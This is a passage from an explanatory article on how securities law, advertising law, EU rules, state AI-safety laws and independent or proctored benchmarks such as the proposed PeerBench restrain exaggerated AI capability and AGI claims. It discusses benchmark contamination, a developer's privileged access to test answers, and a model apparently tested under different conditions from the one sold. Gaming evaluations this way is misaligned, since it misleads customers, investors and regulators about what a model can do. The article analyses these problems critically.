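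These cases, like the FTC's, are about products that barely existed, but the next ones may not be. On 30 October the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures. Gesmer Updegrove expects the agency to focus on revenue and financing rather than on whether the technology works (*SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026).

Investors can also sue over such claims. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) cites figures showing that class actions over AI claims more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. In a class action filed in June 2025, investors allege that the medical company Tempus AI overstated the value of its contracts and its AI capabilities. According to Legal 500, the number of such suits has kept rising in 2026.

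A stock-market listing makes these suits much more dangerous to a company. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if the documents for a share sale, including the prospectus, misstate a material fact or leave out one that investors need to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and most don't have to prove that they read the prospectus. Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at $100 each with a prospectus that overstates its test results, and the price drops to $70 when the truth comes out. Investors could claim up to $300 million, minus any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. That is over 300 times what Cox and its partners paid, and it could outweigh the gain from an exaggerated claim.

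Anthropic has faced this liability since it listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI will if it goes ahead with its own listing. Vague optimism is usually immaterial under securities law too, but opinions get closer scrutiny in a prospectus. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't untrue just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. A company that wrote "we believe we have achieved AGI" would therefore have to consider any unfavourable test results it hadn't published. Its lawyers would probably insist on defining AGI or deleting the sentence.

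Remarks outside the prospectus, such as those at a product launch, come under a different rule, 10b-5. It requires investors to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood cost them money. Nvidia is already a listed company, so the rule applied to Jensen Huang when he wrote that AGI had arrived. But Nvidia's shares didn't react, which would make a loss very hard to prove. Securities law is better suited to statements like his mistaken chip count, which he later corrected, because a chip count can be checked and bears on Nvidia's sales.

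### Competitors, self-regulation and Europe

Rivals know better than any regulator how to find the flaws in a benchmark table, and a federal statute, the Lanham Act, lets them sue over false advertising. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) explains that courts presume a literally false claim deceived customers. If the claim is true but misleading, the rival has to show what message customers took from it, usually with a survey. Venable gives "We have the best pizza in the world" as an example of likely puffery. OpenAI's statement that Astra "is the best model for software engineering to date" is easier to check, since OpenAI's own table had Astra leading on only three of six coding tests. But a developer that sued over a rival's superlatives would open its own to the same legal challenge.

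A complaint to the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, is a milder option. The division's decisions aren't legally binding, though regulators and plaintiffs can use them as evidence. Fleischaker lists three faults the division often finds in advertising for AI: features that aren't available yet, demonstrations of performance that the product can't consistently deliver, and productivity claims that rest on users' impressions. The second fits a launch video that shows the best of many attempts. Mondaq's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that competitors still bring many challenges to "#1" claims, so a developer that advertises first place on an index could face one.

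The European Union's main law on misleading claims, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, resembles the FTC's test and also allows exaggeration that nobody would take literally. A true claim can break the law if it deceives the average consumer and is likely to change a purchase, and authorities can require a seller to prove factual claims. For violations across several member states, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of annual turnover in those countries. A company with €5 billion of sales there could be fined €200 million, far more than the FTC has obtained over AI claims. The directive protects only consumers, so the buyer of the accounting product would have to rely on the weaker rules on advertising between businesses. Enforcement against AI companies has focused on warnings about errors. In June 2025, for instance, Italy's competition authority opened a case against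 DeepSeek over whether it adequately warned users that its chatbot could give false answers.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most capable AI models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

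ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't cover a false claim to have reached AGI unless the claim also concerns a danger on this scale. A company would break the law if it falsely told the public that its model couldn't help with a devastating cyberattack. Judging by the law's wording, a company that invented such a danger for publicity would break it too. The rule could apply to statements like Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, although the evidence on exploiting software flaws largely supported that warning.

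New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As first passed, it prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the documents that developers have to produce under the Act, according to the National Law Review. That wording would cover a published safety plan but not a press briefing. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that takes in $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The amendment also limited the heaviest duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

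### Who tests the models, and who pays

Outside testing can expose an overstated score within hours, while a lawsuit takes years. But testers depend on money and access, which often come from the companies they test.

| Check | Who pays | Who gets early access | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | donors, business clients, sometimes developers | evaluators the developer chooses | abilities without a benchmark; most unreleased models |
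| Published test conditions | the developer | selected journalists and partners | tests the developer left out; readers who stop at the headline |
| Separate labels for each harness | the evaluator | the same chosen evaluators | harnesses that nobody ran |
| Customers' own tests | the customer | large customers invited to previews | tasks the customer didn't think of; other buyers never see the results |

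Funding from a developer can complicate a benchmark's independence. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers, and neither disclosed this at first. Paying for a test doesn't prove that a company trained on it, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The paper itself concedes that widespread misconduct is hard to prove. Still, OpenAI had access to questions that its rivals hadn't seen.

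Early access puts subtle pressure on evaluators not to annoy developers. A developer decides which testers can try a model before launch, and evaluators get more attention for a score published on launch day than for one published a week later. The Astra launch is somewhat reassuring, because Artificial Analysis published a score on launch day that put Astra behind a rival.

Harness labels would have prevented the worst misunderstanding of Astra's ARC score, and they take almost no effort to add. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already separated kinds of system before Astra came out, and it marked "preview" results as unofficial. But at the time it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so neither of Astra's best runs, at about $19,000 and $26,000, would have appeared. A cost limit stops a company from reaching the top by spending more, but it also hides what the model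 can do with a bigger budget.

The tests most relevant to customers are the ones they run themselves. Suppose a firm should keep paying someone to check its documents unless the model's error rate is below 1%. By the arithmetic of the accounting example, it would need about 300 documents without a mistake before it could reasonably let the checker go. A firm can afford such a test but a subscriber can't, and the firm has to repeat it whenever the developer replaces the model.

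### An exam for AI models

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, think AI companies should sit proctored exams, as students do, instead of grading themselves. They point out that public tests leak into training data. In one audit, GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from a well-known exam 57% of the time, well above chance. The choice of questions can also unfairly favor one model. If two models each solve a different half of all tasks, a test containing only tasks the second fails will make the first look better, even though they solve equally many overall.

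Their prototype, PeerBench, works as follows. A contributor writes a secret test and submits a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody can alter the test later without detection. Registered models answer the questions, and at least three reviewers grade the quality of the test from −1 to 2. The weight of the test in the models' scores is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

where q is the average grade and ρ is the contributor's reputation. After use, the system publishes the test with all the answers and never counts it again. Contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat.

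Some of the details need work. A test graded 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets a weight of 0.6, while one graded 0.8 from a contributor with no reputation gets 0.56, so a veteran's mediocre test counts for more than a newcomer's good one. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, so a reviewer who spots a flaw the others missed is at a disadvantage.

Timing is a harder problem, because models tested on different questions on different days aren't strictly comparable. Wohnig and colleagues suggest scheduled exams that all models take together, in windows of one day, two days, four days and so on. But a 64-day window would be longer than the seven weeks a typical model spends in first place. The prototype therefore mostly scores models on request, even though a developer may have seen similar questions when one of its earlier models took the exam.

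Wohnig and colleagues propose that an existing neutral body, such as the US standards institute NIST or the industry group MLCommons, or a new nonprofit host the exam, with modest entry fees and public money to support academics. Charging every entrant would be better than relying on a benchmark that one developer pays for. The exam would still not prove that the model a company connects to it is the one the company sells, which was the complaint about Meta's Llama 4. Someone would also have to buy the commercial version and check that it gets similar scores.

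### Restraints that reach a claim of AGI

A secure exam could confirm a score of 99.9%, but it couldn't confirm a claim of AGI that comes without a definition, because the examiners wouldn't know what to test. Regulators and competitors have the same difficulty, which gives developers a perverse incentive to make vague claims instead of testable ones. Suppose two companies have equally good models. One advertises that its model scores 100% on the tests in *A Definition of AGI*, and the other welcomes customers to the AGI era. Rivals can rerun the first company's tests, and the FTC can demand its evidence. The second company has made the larger claim, but that claim is much harder to challenge.

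Prospectuses and contracts can restrain claims about AGI, though they do little for ordinary subscribers. A company that mentions AGI in a prospectus may have to disclose the basis for its opinion. Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI reportedly could depend on AGI, and with billions of dollars at stake, both companies have a strong reason to agree on what the word means or to fight over it in court.

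The EU has dealt with a similar problem in environmental advertising. Since 27 September 2026, its rules have prohibited sellers from using general terms such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Regulators couldn't copy the rule exactly, since there is no recognised standard for AGI, but they could require any company that advertises AGI to state its definition, publish the test and give the result. Such a rule would probably not cover an executive who tells reporters that he personally thinks AGI has arrived, so companies would soon leave such claims to their executives.
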